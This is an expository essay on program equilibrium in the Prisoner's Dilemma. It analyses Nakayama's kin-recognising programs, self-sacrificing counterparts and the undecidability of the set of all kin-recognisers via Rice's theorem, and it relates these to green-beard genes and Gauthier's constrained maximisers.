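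The theorem also allows correct answers about any particular program. Rice noted that "there will exist special methods for particular functions." For any finite list of opponents, some program gives the right answer about every one of them, since it can store the answers, even if nobody knows which program that is. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois give a similar example, the set of numbers n for which π, written in binary, contains n ones in a row. Either every n is in the set or the set has a largest member. A simple program decides the set in either case, so the set is decidable even if no one can tell which program does it.

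In practice, the most important freedom is to answer "don't know". A player could delete the comments and extra spaces from its opponent's text, rename the variables in a standard order, do the same to its own text, and compare the results. If they match, the two programs behave alike. If they don't, the player could run both programs on a few thousand inputs with a time limit, and a single difference between their answers would prove that they behave differently. If it found no difference, it would answer "don't know", and a cautious player would then defect. Such a player would never cooperate with a program that behaves differently from itself, but it would defect against some that behave the same.

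A programmer can always improve a test like this but never complete it. Suppose R is a test for programs that behave as S does, and that it always halts and never wrongly outputs C. Let Z be the program built from R as before. R cannot output C on Z, since Z would then always defect and the C would be wrong. So R outputs D and misses Z, which does behave as S does. The programmer can add Z to R as a special case, but the same construction applied to the improved test gives a new program that it misses.

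None of this limits how often a test is right about the programs people actually write. Rice's theorem does not rule out the performance of the language models that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested, nor would it rule out a model that predicted every one of their strategies correctly.

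## How can programs with different texts recognise each other as kin?

Every test for sameness of behaviour misses some programs, but a programmer can choose a test that is easy to apply and still accepts infinitely many. Nakayama does this by letting two programs cooperate if each is a copy of the same original with added instructions that do nothing. The programs that come from one original form a family whose members can all recognise one another.

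### Adding instructions that do nothing

Take a program P and two instructions, A and B, that have no effect when they run and don't interfere with any other instruction. Anyone can add As and Bs to the end of P, in any number and any order, without changing P's behaviour. The resulting programs are P's *descendants*, and P counts as a descendant of itself. If P does not already end in A or B, its descendants with at most three additions are:

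| Additions | Descendants | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | P | 1 |
| 1 | PA, PB | 2 |
| 2 | PAA, PAB, PBA, PBB | 4 |
| 3 | PAAA, PAAB, PABA, PABB, PBAA, PBAB, PBBA, PBBB | 8 |

That makes 15 programs. With up to ten additions there are 2,047, and with no limit there are infinitely many.

Two programs are *kin* if they have an ancestor in common. PA and PB are kin because both descend from P, although neither descends from the other. To test whether two programs are kin, we remove every A and B from the end of each text and compare what is left. PAB and PBBA both reduce to P, so they are kin. If Q is a different program that doesn't end in A or B, QAB reduces to Q, so it is not kin to either of them.

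The test removes additions only from the end. Suppose someone puts an A at the beginning of P instead. The new program, AP, behaves exactly as P does, but nothing can be removed from its end, and its text differs from P's, so the test does not count the two as kin. AP has its own family, including APA and APB, whose members all behave as P does.

The stripped text serves as a family name, and any other decidable way of sorting programs into families can also provide such names. Boege (2016) proves in *On permutations with decidable cycles* that, for every decidable equivalence relation, a program can compute a label for each item so that two items are related exactly when their labels match. The smallest number related to an item can always serve as its label.

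### The search for an ancestor

In the later version of the paper, Nakayama no longer relies on one particular kind of padding and instead states what any scheme of descent must satisfy. Each program e has a set of descendants, which contains e and some, but not all, of the other programs that behave as e does. There are three assumptions:

1. The set of descendants of e is decidable.
2. No descendant of e has a smaller index than e.
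3. If two programs have a descendant in common, all the descendants of one are also descendants of the other.

The third assumption makes kinship an equivalence relation. Suppose x and y have a common ancestor w, and y and z have a common ancestor v. Then y descends from both w and v, so one of these has all the other's descendants among its own. Whichever has the larger set is an ancestor of x, y and z, so x and z are kin. Human kinship is different, because a child is related to both parents, who are usually not related to each other.

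The second assumption keeps the search for an ancestor finite. If x has index 5,000 and y has index 7,000, any common ancestor must have an index between 0 and 5,000. A program can check each of these 5,001 candidates to see whether x and y both descend from it. If none is a common ancestor, x and y are strangers. Without this limit, the search would still find a common ancestor whenever there was one, but it would run for ever on strangers, so kinship would be only semi-decidable.

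A finite search can be far too long to carry out. With the base-256 coding used earlier, a text of 100 characters has an index of about 240 digits, so no computer could try all the smaller indices. Stripping the padding gives the same answer almost immediately.

The first assumption must mean that a single program decides, for every e and every x, whether x descends from e. It isn't enough for each set of descendants to be decidable separately. Boege gives an example of an undecidable relation whose classes are all decidable, and it is easy to construct one for descendants. Suppose every program descends from itself, and eA also descends from e exactly when e doesn't end in A and halts on its own index. Suppose there are no other descendants. Each set of descendants then has one or two members, so each is decidable, and the other two assumptions also hold. But a program that could always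 tell whether e and eA are kin would solve the halting problem. The padding scheme avoids this because the same stripping procedure works for every program.

### From a kin relation to a kin-recogniser

A kin-recogniser is a program that cooperates with its own kin and defects against everyone else. Nakayama's proof that self-recognisers exist relies only on the fact that a program can decide whether two texts are equal. A program can also decide kinship, so the same proof works with kinship in place of equality, and the recursion theorem gives a kin-recogniser x.

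All of x's kin are kin-recognisers too. If y is kin to x, then y behaves as x does, so it cooperates with exactly the programs that are kin to x. These are also the programs that are kin to y, because kinship is an equivalence relation. Any two members of the family therefore cooperate with each other.

In Python, a space can serve as A and the symbol `#` as B, since `#` starts a comment, which Python ignores. A small change to the self-recogniser shown earlier makes it a kin-recogniser:

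```
s = 's = %r\nmove = "C" if opponent.rstrip(" #") == s %% s else "D"'
move = "C" if opponent.rstrip(" #") == s % s else "D"
```

The expression `opponent.rstrip(" #")` removes every space and `#` from the end of the opponent's text. The program then compares the result with its own original text, which it builds from the template as before. A space at the end of the second line made the self-recogniser defect against its near-copy, but it doesn't affect this comparison.

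Suppose two players each pick a program at random from this program's 15 closest relatives, counting the program itself. Whichever they pick, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If the players picked from 15 self-recognisers with different texts, the programs would cooperate only when both players chose the same one. Each player would get 3 in that case and 1 otherwise, for an average of (3 + 14 × 1)/15, or about 1.13.

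The recursion theorem requires only that the relation be decidable, but mutual cooperation also requires that related programs cooperate in return. Having texts of equal length is a decidable equivalence relation, so some program cooperates with exactly the opponents whose texts are as long as its own. Anyone can pad a program that always defects to that length, and it then gets 4 while the cooperating program gets 0. A kin-recogniser cannot lose this way, because all its kin behave as it does.

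### The program that sacrifices itself

Suppose the extra space in the Python program goes at the end of the first line instead of the second. Call the original program P and the edited one Z. The template hasn't changed, so Z still constructs P's text and cooperates with P and all P's descendants. But when P strips Z's text, the space in the middle remains, so P defects, as do all its descendants. Z gets 0 against each of them and they get 4. Two copies of Z defect against each other, since neither belongs to P's family.

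Nakayama calls a program like Z *self-sacrificing* and proves that every kin-recogniser x has one. The family of x is decidable, and all its members behave as x does. By Rice's theorem, the class of all programs that behave as x does is undecidable, so it must include some program outside the family. That program cooperates with every member of the family, but they all defect against it.

There must be infinitely many such programs. If there were only finitely many, one could decide the whole class, which is impossible, by checking a list of them and then testing for membership of the family. Nor can any program recognise all the self-sacrificing programs of this kind, because a program that could do so, combined with the family test, would also decide the whole class.

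Nakayama's definition of a self-sacrificing program changed between the two versions. In 2000, a program qualified if it defected against itself and cooperated with some other program. Howard's two programs that recognise each other but not themselves would both qualify, although neither sacrifices anything. The later definition requires every opponent the program cooperates with to defect against it. As written, a program that never cooperates meets this requirement, so the definition should also require the program to cooperate with at least one opponent.

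Nakayama also wrote in 2000 that such an altruist should exist for any decidable equivalence relation. This is true only if related programs behave alike. If all programs count as related, for example, the corresponding recogniser cooperates with everyone.

### Which programs survive?

To compare these players, Nakayama adds a kin-recogniser x and its self-sacrificing counterpart z to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each row below gives one player's own payoffs against the four possible opponents:

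| | Against C | Against D | Against x | Against z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **D** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **x** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **z** | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The only evolutionarily stable strategy in this table is x. In a population of only z, every player gets 1, but a single x gets 4 in every match, so x spreads.

Suppose members meet at random in a large population in which a share p plays x, a share r plays z, and the rest always defect. The average payoffs are 1 + 2p + 3r for x, 1 for the defectors and 1 − p for z. If 60% play x, 30% defect and 10% play z, the averages are 2.5, 1 and 0.4. The altruists do worse than the defectors, and their sacrifices raise the family's average. If there are no family members, however, z gets 1, the same as a defector, because it never meets anyone for whom it would sacrifice itself. It could then persist by chance. Nakayama therefore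 says that z is unstable as long as a kin-recogniser is in the population.

The table has only one member of the family. If its relatives may enter too, no single member is evolutionarily stable in the usual sense, because PA does just as well as P in a population of Ps and nothing drives it out. Nakayama therefore defines stability for a set of programs. The definition is a special case of one that B. Thomas published in 1985, and it has three conditions:

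1. All members of the set get the same payoff against one another.
2. Any two members form a Nash equilibrium.
3. If an outsider does as well against a member as the member's best opponents do, then the member does better against that outsider than the outsider does against itself.

A family of kin-recognisers meets all three conditions. Its members get 3 against one another, and an outsider gets at most 1 against any of them, so the situation in the third condition never arises. This argument covers every program that could enter, not just the four in the table.

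The advantage of cooperating with kin applies equally to every family, including a self-recogniser's family of one, so it doesn't predict which family will take over. Suppose two families make up 60% and 40% of a population, and each program scores 3 against kin and 1 against others. Members of the larger family average 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2 and members of the smaller average 1.8. The larger family's initial size therefore gives it the higher score, and it grows. A more tolerant test for kinship helps only if the population contains the additional relatives it recognises.

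Nakayama notes that these results are consistent with kin selection, the biological theory that natural selection can favour helping relatives. *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast* (Wu and Han, 2026) gives the condition for this as rb − c > 0, where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient and r is how closely the two are related. In Nakayama's game, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the opponent's by 3, whatever the opponent does. Kin selection would therefore favour cooperating if r were more than 1/3, as it is for full siblings (1/2) but not for first cousins (1/8).

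A gene can spread through help that nobody returns, if enough of the recipients carry copies of it. In the program game, a kin-recogniser instead gets help back in the same match. The self-sacrificing program benefits in neither way, because it helps only programs with other texts, which don't help it in return, and defects against its own copies.

### Does bounded rationality explain the altruism?

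Nakayama finds it somewhat surprising that the existence of a kin-recogniser implies the existence of such an altruist, and attributes the altruism to bounded rationality. If players were perfectly rational, each could treat every program that behaves as it does as kin. No program could then behave as x does and still be a stranger to x, so the altruist would not exist.

This is right in that some altruists of this kind exist whatever decidable kin relation a programmer chooses. But they exist only as some of the infinitely many possible programs, including foolish ones, and the result gives no reason for anyone to submit such an altruist. In the table, z never does better than x or D, and it does worse than both against x.

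Rice's theorem also doesn't explain why any particular altruist loses. Z gets 0 because P removes spaces only from the end of a text. A programmer could write a more tolerant test, and a program with Z's extra space could then belong to the family. The theorem implies only that every such test will still exclude some other altruists.

"Bounded rationality" usually refers to limits on memory, time or attention, which a better-equipped player would not have. The limit here applies to every program, however fast. Suppose we gave all players a device that correctly answered any halting question about ordinary programs. They could then decide whether two ordinary programs that always answer behave alike. But the players would now be programs that use the device. The proof of Rice's theorem applies to those programs too, and they would have altruists of their own. Players therefore could not approach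 perfect rationality in Nakayama's sense by becoming more powerful if their opponents became more powerful in the same way.

The program is altruistic in the biological sense, because its moves benefit others and leave it worse off. The word doesn't imply that it cares about the family, since Z and P differ only by one misplaced space. Nakayama suggests that the extinction of such programs would explain why one-sided altruism is rare in real life, but the model provides no evidence that altruistic people or animals resemble these programs, which the explanation would require.

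### Comparing only the part that plays the game

Nakayama suggests that descendants might also contain larger subroutines unrelated to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Howard's proposal to compare only the subroutines used for this game would ignore such differences too. The two programs could keep records of earlier matches, as long as they did not consult them in this game.

This test tolerates far more variety than padding does, but it is harder to carry out. A program can contain the agreed subroutine and still defect, either by never running it or by ignoring its result. A program that only searched its opponent's text for the subroutine would cooperate with such a defector and get 0. To be safe, it would have to find out which subroutine determines the opponent's move. No program can always do this, because an opponent might run some program M and call the agreed subroutine only if M halts,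 and no program can decide for every M whether it halts.

The tournament rules could solve this problem by requiring each entry to put its Prisoner's Dilemma subroutine in a separate file, which would be the only file run during the match. Programs would then need to compare only those files. But each file would be a complete program for this game, so the comparison would be the same as MIRROR's. It would fail if one file had an extra space, unless the programs also stripped the padding.

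The impostor is like a green-beard mutant that carries the label but doesn't help others who carry it. A padding family is as safe from such impostors as MIRROR is, because the stripped text contains every instruction that affects the move. The subroutine test is safe only if the rules guarantee that the subroutine determines the move.

Biologists have proposed several green-beard genes since Howard doubted that any existed in nature. Katoh-Kurasawa, Lehmann and Shaulsky (2024), in *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum*, studied one of these in a soil amoeba whose cells gather when food runs out. About 80% of the cells become spores, and the rest die to form a stalk that helps the spores disperse. The cells recognise one another by a signal protein and a matching receptor. The researchers removed the receptor but not the signal from some cells,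 then mixed these with an equal number of normal cells. The altered cells produced more than seven times as many spores as they did on their own, and the normal cells produced 24% fewer. The altered cells exploited only partners with a matching signal, as the green-beard theory predicts.

The same experiments produced one-sided altruists. Cells with a permanently active receptor contributed more to the stalk, and their normal partners produced about 24% more spores. None of the activating mutations matched a variant known from wild populations, as expected if such altruists die out, which Nakayama's model predicts for z. However, the altruistic cells did not produce significantly fewer spores, so the experiment does not show that their altruism would eliminate them.

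Some yeasts come closer to MIRROR. *Kin discrimination in social yeast is mediated by cell surface receptors* describes surface proteins that bind to the same variant of themselves on other cells, so a single protein is both the label and its detector. But the cells compare only the product of a gene, whereas MIRROR compares the entire program.

### Is there a largest family?

Nakayama concludes that the kin-recogniser is "one of logically maximal, as well as behaviorally reasonable extensions" of the self-recogniser. If "maximal" means that no decidable family could be larger, this is mistaken. Let F be a decidable family whose members all behave alike. Rice's theorem implies that F leaves out some program z with the same behaviour. Adding z to F gives a larger family that is still decidable, since a program can check whether a text is z and, if it isn't, apply the test for F. Nakayama's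 appendix also states that a finite union of decidable sets is decidable. The same argument applies to the enlarged family, so there is no largest one.

Enlarging the set does not make its existing members more cooperative, because their texts have not changed and they still defect against z. To get more cooperation, a programmer has to write a new recogniser with a more tolerant test. In Python, for example, a new program could strip its opponent's text and accept either its own text or its own text with a space added at the end of the first line. Both versions would behave alike, and they and all their descendants would cooperate with one another, whereas under the old test they would have formed two separate families.

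The same improvement is possible for every decidable kin relation. For any total program x, we can write a program x′ that first checks whether it is kin to x under the relation. If so, x′ makes the opposite of x's move against every opponent. If not, it behaves as x does. The two cannot be kin, because kin behave alike and x′ would then behave differently from x. So x′ behaves as x does, though it is a stranger to x. A machine can construct x′ from the text of x, so the recursion theorem gives a program q that cooperates with its own kin and with the kin of q′, and with nobody else. All these programs behave alike, so every member of the two families cooperates with every other.

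In *Computability in the Lattice of Equivalence Relations*, Moyen and Simonsen (2017) describe the limit by ordering relations from finer to coarser, where a coarser relation groups more programs together. In these terms, Rice's theorem means that the only decidable relation that groups together all programs with the same behaviour is the one that groups every program together. A kin relation can be made coarser many times and remain decidable, but it can never reach sameness of behaviour.

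Suppose two groups of programmers use different complete kin relations and agree to count the kin of kin as kin, however long the chain. Moyen and Simonsen prove that the combined relation can be undecidable even if a program can decide each of the original relations with very little memory. In their proof, one relation links the state of a computation at each even-numbered step to the next state, and the other does the same for odd-numbered steps. Each relation is easy to check because it involves only one step at a time. The combined relation links the starting state to a final state exactly when the computation halts.

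We can apply this to programs by taking a single program and adding comments that describe the states. All the resulting texts behave alike, so each relation is a legitimate kin relation. A programmer can always combine two particular families, but there may be no program that applies the combined relation to every pair of texts.

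## Can a program recognise every kin-recogniser, whatever its family?

Kin-recognisers from different families defect against each other. In the earlier example of a population split between two families, this kept both families' averages below the 3 that everyone could have got. A programmer can merge particular families by writing a more tolerant test. At the end of both versions of the paper, Nakayama considers a more ambitious program that cooperates with every kin-recogniser, whatever its family.

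Nakayama argues that no program can recognise every kin-recogniser, because no program can decide which programs are kin-recognisers. This undecidability claim is true, but the published proof fails because it applies Rice's theorem to a set that is not a behavioural class. A proof using the recursion theorem works. Even a player that could recognise every kin-recogniser would do worse than one that always defected, so undecidability is not the main obstacle.

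### The set of all kin-recognisers

For a given kin relation, KIN is the set of all kin-recognisers. A program x is in KIN if, against every opponent y, it outputs C when y is kin to x and D otherwise.

P, the two-line Python kin-recogniser in the previous section, is in KIN. If we rename its variable `s` to `t` throughout, including inside the template, we get another kin-recogniser, Q. The two texts still differ after we strip the spaces and `#` symbols from their ends, so P and Q belong to different families and defect against each other. Every other legal variable name gives another family, so KIN contains infinitely many families.

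Nakayama reasons that if KIN were decidable, there would be a program x with this behaviour:

φₓ(y) = C if x and y are both in KIN, and D otherwise.

Cooperation would then extend from one family to all families. According to the 2000 paper, Rice's theorem "stands in the way", because KIN is neither empty nor the set of all programs. In the later version, the reason given is that kin-recognisers compute some, but not all, of the computable functions. Both versions add that neither KIN nor its complement is semi-decidable.

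Nakayama also gives the intuitive reason that, to be sure y is a kin-recogniser, a procedure would have to check that y responds correctly to each of infinitely many opponents. This explains why nobody can settle the question just by running y, but it doesn't rule out analysing y's text, which can sometimes cover infinitely many cases at once. For example, a person who reads P's two lines can see that it is a kin-recogniser without testing it against any opponents.

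### Why Rice's theorem does not apply

*Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024), which extends Rice's theorem to a type of neural network, states the original theorem for Turing machines (TMs): "Any nontrivial extensional property of TMs is undecidable." A property is extensional if the programs that have it form a behavioural class. The theorem requires this because a set that is neither empty nor everything can still be decidable. For example, any programmer can write a test for even numbers.

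KIN is not a behavioural class. The self-sacrificing program Z is P with one misplaced space. It computes the same function as P but defects against its own copies. A kin-recogniser must cooperate with its own copies, because every program is kin to itself, so P is in KIN and Z is not. Nakayama proves that every kin-recogniser has a self-sacrificing counterpart, so the paper contains a counterexample to its own use of Rice's theorem.

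The same reasoning would also prove things that are false. A program can decide the set containing only P by comparing texts, but by this argument the set would be undecidable, because the function P computes is not the only computable function.

Rice's theorem does establish that the larger set of all programs that behave as some kin-recogniser does is undecidable. This set contains KIN and all the self-sacrificing counterparts. Rice's theorem alone does not rule out that KIN is a decidable part of it, just as P's family is a decidable part of the undecidable set of programs that behave as P does.

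The mistake is easy to make because informal statements of the theorem often omit the condition. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) introduces the theorem informally as the claim that computers cannot answer any non-trivial question about a program from its code alone. Taken literally, this would mean that a computer cannot decide whether a program is shorter than a thousand characters. The formal statement that follows is about sets of functions and is correct.

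Nakayama uses the theorem correctly elsewhere in the 2000 paper, to show that no program can decide whether its opponent is a player of the Prisoner's Dilemma, or whether that opponent always reaches a decision. Both questions are only about behaviour. The argument about KIN would also be correct for some very coarse relations. If all programs count as kin, for example, a kin-recogniser is a program that cooperates with every opponent, and such programs form a behavioural class. But the argument fails for every relation in which kin behave alike, and the paper is about those relations.

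### A proof that works

Suppose that T is a program that always halts and correctly answers whether a given program is in KIN. By the recursion theorem, there is a program x that does the following when it reads an opponent's index y:

1. Run T on x for y steps.
2. If T has answered yes by then, make the wrong move for a kin-recogniser: D if y is kin to x, and C if it isn't.
3. Otherwise make the right move: C if y is kin to x, and D if it isn't.

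Suppose T answers yes after 40,000 steps. Then x makes the wrong move against every opponent whose index is 40,000 or more. Only texts of one or two characters have smaller indices under the base-256 coding used earlier, so x defects against its own copies and cooperates with almost every stranger. So x is not a kin-recogniser, and T's answer is wrong.

Suppose instead that T answers no. Then x never finds a yes, however large y is, so it makes the right move against every opponent and is a kin-recogniser. T's answer is wrong again, so T cannot exist and KIN is undecidable.

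The proof requires only that a program can decide kinship. It therefore covers every decidable equivalence relation, as Nakayama claimed in 2000.

This proof does not rely on opponents that run for ever. Because x runs T for a limited number of steps and then applies a decidable test, it always makes a move. So even if the rules guaranteed that every opponent would make a move, no program could pick out all the kin-recognisers among them.

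*On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* lists three things that a proof of Rice's theorem from the recursion theorem requires: the ability to run either of two given programs, a way to choose between them, and self-reference. The proof above has the same parts but uses self-reference twice. In a proof of Rice's theorem, one can fix in advance a program that has the property and one that lacks it. But no single behaviour makes every program a kin-recogniser, because the right moves depend on the program's own family. So x uses its own text both to compute T's answer about x and to determine which opponents are its kin.

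### How hard is it to recognise a kin-recogniser?

The same program x shows that KIN is not semi-decidable. Suppose T halts with yes on exactly the members of KIN and may run for ever on other programs. If T answers yes on x, then x later makes wrong moves, so the answer is false. If T never answers, x is a kin-recogniser that T fails to confirm. The limit on the number of steps is essential, because without it x might wait for ever for an answer.

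No program halts on exactly the programs outside KIN. Suppose that a program U did. By the recursion theorem, there is a program v that runs U on v with no time limit and, if U halts, plays as a kin-recogniser. If U halts, v is a kin-recogniser, so U should not have halted on it. If U runs for ever, v never makes a move and is therefore outside KIN, so U should have halted on it.

Both of Nakayama's further claims are therefore true, but the original proofs have the same gap as before, because they rely on theorems about behavioural classes: the Rice–Shapiro theorem and another from Nigel Cutland's textbook *Computability*.

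Unlike x, v may never move, and any proof about the complement needs such programs. If an opponent always answers, a procedure can run it on 0, 1, 2 and so on, and check each move against the kin relation. An opponent that is not a kin-recogniser will eventually make a wrong move. So among programs that always answer, a procedure can eventually detect every one that is not a kin-recogniser, but no procedure can confirm every one that is.

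Nakayama calls the problem "far more difficult" than the halting problem. We can say exactly how difficult it is:

- Given any program M, a machine can write a program that runs M on its input y, discards the result and then plays as a kin-recogniser. This program is in KIN exactly when M is total.
- Given any program x, a machine can write a program that runs x on y and halts only if x makes the right move for a kin-recogniser. This program is total exactly when x is in KIN.

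Deciding which programs are kin-recognisers is therefore exactly as hard as deciding which programs are total, which is harder than the halting problem. With a device that solved the halting problem, we could confirm that a program is not total by checking inputs one by one until we found one on which it does not halt. But even with this device, no program could decide totality in every case.

### Would an oracle for KIN help?

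An *oracle* is an imaginary device that correctly answers questions no program can decide. A player with an oracle for KIN could follow Nakayama's formula and cooperate if it and its opponent were both in KIN.

But a player x that follows the formula cannot be in KIN. If it were, it would cooperate with every member of KIN, including P and Q. As a kin-recogniser, it would also have to defect against everyone outside its own family, and P and Q belong to different families. Since x is not in KIN, under the formula it defects against every opponent. The same result holds for any decidable kin relation, because if x were in KIN, its family would have to be the whole of KIN, and a program can decide a family but not KIN.

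Conversely, every program that always defects satisfies the formula. Such a program defects against its own copies, so it is not in KIN, and the formula then requires it to defect against everyone. A program with the behaviour Nakayama wrote down therefore exists and needs no oracle, but it never cooperates.

The 2000 paper wrongly describes "x and y are both in KIN" as an equivalence relation. An equivalence relation must relate every program to itself, and this one doesn't do so for programs outside KIN. We could repair the relation by letting x cooperate if both programs are in KIN or neither is, but the result is worse. For the same reason as before, x cannot be in KIN, so it cooperates with exactly those programs that are not kin-recognisers. These include every program that always defects, and x gets 0 against each of them.

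A third possibility is to leave x out of the formula, so that x cooperates whenever y is in KIN. A player with an oracle can do this. But x would cooperate with both P and Q, so it is not a kin-recogniser. Any program that is kin to a kin-recogniser is one too, so x is a stranger to all of them. Every kin-recogniser therefore defects against x, getting 4 while x gets 0. Two copies of x defect against each other and get 1 each. A player would do better to defect against everyone.

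Perfect recognition does not help x because the programs it recognises do not recognise it. Nakayama does not regard the lack of cooperation between families as a defect, since unrelated real players need not cooperate either. Cooperation across families would require a new kind of program whose members accept one another.

### A club open to everyone who follows its rule

Suppose we define a club of programs without mentioning families. Its members are exactly those programs that cooperate with every member and defect against all other programs. Any program that followed this rule would be a member, so none would be left out the way Z is left out of P's family.

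The difficulty arises even when the only candidates are P, Z and a program that always defects. Among these three, P and Z each cooperate only with P.

| Proposed members | Programs that follow the rule |
|---|---|
| P | P and Z |
| P and Z | None |
| None | The defector |
| The defector | None |

The two columns never match. If P is the only member, Z also follows the rule and must be a member too. But once Z is a member, neither P nor Z follows the rule, since both defect against Z. If the club is empty, the defector follows the rule, because it defects against everyone. Once the defector is a member, it breaks the rule by defecting against itself, so the club is empty again. The four other combinations fail too, because no candidate cooperates with exactly those programs.

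A club with P as its only member would be consistent if Z were not among the candidates. But if every program is a candidate, Rice's theorem shows that replacing P with a better program cannot avoid the problem, because the replacement would still leave a program like Z outside the club.

Suppose the club has a member x. Since x outputs C on exactly the members and D on all other programs, x decides membership. Any program that behaves as x does also follows the rule and is therefore a member, so the club is a behavioural class. It contains x and excludes programs that never halt, so by Rice's theorem it is undecidable. But x decides it, so the club cannot have a member. It cannot be empty either, because programs that always defect would then qualify, so no such club exists.

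Loosening the rule to admit every program that cooperates with all the members, however it treats outsiders, also leads to a contradiction. Nakayama's "highly irrational" player defects against its own copies and cooperates with everyone else. If this program is a member, it breaks the rule by defecting against itself. If it is not a member, it cooperates with all the members and should have been admitted. The contradiction resembles Bertrand Russell's puzzle about a barber who shaves exactly those people who do not shave themselves, and it does not depend on Rice's theorem.

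The definition becomes consistent if the club may leave out some of the programs that follow its rule. A club is then any set of programs that each cooperate with the set's members and no others. A family of kin-recognisers is such a club, although Z and infinitely many other programs follow its rule without being members. Such clubs can be very inclusive. A programmer could write a version of P that renames the variable in a standard way before comparing texts, so that versions with different variable names all belong to one club. But someone still has to choose which programs to leave out, and two groups of programmers may choose differently.

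### Are Gauthier's constrained maximisers defined in a circle?

Philosophers have met a similar problem in describing people. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier argued that it is rational to become a constrained maximiser, roughly someone who cooperates with others disposed to cooperate and does not exploit them. When two such people meet, each has to know whether the other will cooperate, and each one's decision depends on the other's. *No Place to Hide* (1996) examines solutions by the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Peter Danielson to what its subtitle calls "Gauthier's Coherence Problem".

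A constrained maximiser should cooperate if its opponent would cooperate in return, and otherwise defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is not clear how a program with this rule would move against itself, or whether it would move at all. As Rubinstein noted, if two players both adopt "do the same as the other", the rule does not determine their moves. If one of them adopts "do the opposite" instead, no pair of moves satisfies both rules.

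Nigel Howard avoided this circle by arranging the strategies in levels, so that each can respond only to strategies from the level below. Mutual cooperation is then possible in an equilibrium where one player imitates the other's move and the other cooperates only with an imitator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this leaves open how the players decide which level to play at and which of them imitates.

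In *Artificial Morality*, Danielson wrote programs, called "moral robots", and entered them in a tournament of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of these programs approximates a constrained maximiser. It cooperates with its own copies and with programs that always cooperate, and it defects against programs that always defect. Another approximates what Danielson calls reciprocal cooperation. It does better against programs that always cooperate, because it exploits them, and equally well otherwise. With Nakayama's payoffs, it would get 4 against programs that always cooperate, while the constrained maximiser gets 3. Danielson's constrained maximiser never reaches a move against some opponents. The program shows that one can write particular programs that come close to Gauthier's idea, but not that the idea defines a class of all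 such programs.

Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, defends an openly circular definition in answer to an objection by Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman. Gauthier thought that people should cooperate only if they get at least a fair share of the benefits. Kraus and Coleman replied that someone who also accepts unfair terms gains extra partners, while leaving it to others to discourage unfair demands. Koons therefore proposes a stricter disposition, which is to cooperate only on fair terms and only with people who have the same disposition.

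Koons argues that this circularity is "not vicious", because one can define the disposition in stages:

- At stage 0 are the people who cooperate only on fair terms.
- At stage 1 are those who cooperate only on fair terms and only with people at stage 0.
- At each later stage are those who cooperate only on fair terms and only with people at the stage before.

Someone who belongs to every stage has the full disposition. Danielson's reciprocal cooperators, in Koons's account, correspond to stage 1.

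This construction succeeds where the club failed because its rule says only that a program may cooperate with no programs outside a list. Shortening the list can disqualify some programs but never qualifies new ones. Each stage is therefore contained in the one before, and the stages converge to a definite set. The club's rule also required members to cooperate with every program on the list, so shortening the list could let new programs in, as it did when the list was empty and the defectors qualified.

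We can apply the construction to programs by starting, at stage 0, with all those that never cooperate with an opponent that defects against them. At each later stage, we keep those that cooperate only with programs from the stage before. Every kin-recogniser, whatever its family, passes every stage because it cooperates only with its kin, which cooperate in return. Z fails at stage 0 because P exploits it. So some consistent set contains all the kin-recognisers and excludes their self-sacrificing counterparts.

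The set also contains every program that always defects, since a program that never cooperates cannot cooperate with the wrong opponent. Two members may also defect against each other, as P and Q do. The set is undecidable. For any proposed test, there is a program that runs the test on itself, then always cooperates if the answer is yes and always defects if it is no. The test is wrong either way, because a program that always cooperates fails at stage 0 and one that always defects passes every stage.

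Koons's payoffs depend on more than the definition provides. In a three-person example, everyone gets 5 if all three have the strict disposition. If one person starts accepting unfair terms as well, the other two exclude that person, who gets 0, while they get 2 each. Under Gauthier's original disposition, the person who switched would still have got 5, so the stricter disposition removes the advantage Kraus and Coleman noticed. But everyone gets 5 only if people with the disposition cooperate with one another, and the definition specifies only whom they must refuse, so someone who never cooperated with anyone would also have it.

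We could add the requirement that people with the disposition cooperate, on fair terms, with everyone else who has it. Apart from fairness, this is the club's rule, which no set of programs can satisfy when every program is a candidate. A particular group of people may still be able to satisfy it, as programs can when P and a defector are the only candidates.

Koons also recognises that there are infinitely many such dispositions, one for each conception of fairness, and treats the choice among them as a coordination problem. Two groups with different conceptions would refuse to cooperate with each other even if each were perfectly fair by its own standard, just as P and Q defect against each other although both are kin-recognisers.

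## Does it help to restrict who may play?

The impossibility proofs so far rely on opponents that run for ever or that, before moving, simulate the program trying to recognise them. A tournament could ban such entries, but a ban is useful only if it makes recognition easier and somebody can check that each entry complies. The restrictions that meet both conditions allow only very simple programs, or programs with a fixed limit on their running time.

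### Opponents that always answer

Nakayama calls a program a player of the Prisoner's Dilemma if its outputs over all inputs are exactly C and D. Since no program can decide which programs are players, Nakayama concludes that the game needs "an outside, intelligent umpire". Under a strict reading of the definition, a program that always defects is not a player, because it never outputs C. Nakayama presumably meant that a player outputs nothing except C and D.

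An umpire with a device that solved the halting problem could apply the definition by checking whether a search through all inputs would ever find the output C, whether it would ever find D, and whether it would ever find anything else. But a program can pass this test and still give some opponents no answer. To guarantee that every match produces a result, the umpire would have to know which programs halt on every input, and even this device can't always determine this.

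Suppose we had a good enough umpire, so that every opponent was certain to answer. Take any program M that runs without input, and write a player J that does the following with its opponent's index y:

1. Run M for y steps.
2. If M has halted by then, cooperate. Otherwise defect.

J always answers. If M never halts, J behaves exactly like a program that always defects. If M halts after a million steps, J defects against opponents whose index is below a million and cooperates with all the others. A method for deciding whether J always defects would therefore also decide whether M halts. So whether two programs behave the same is undecidable, even when both always answer.

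The umpire's guarantee that both players always answer helps, because running them on one input after another will then eventually find any difference between them. The search can't confirm that they are the same, though, because it never ends if they are.

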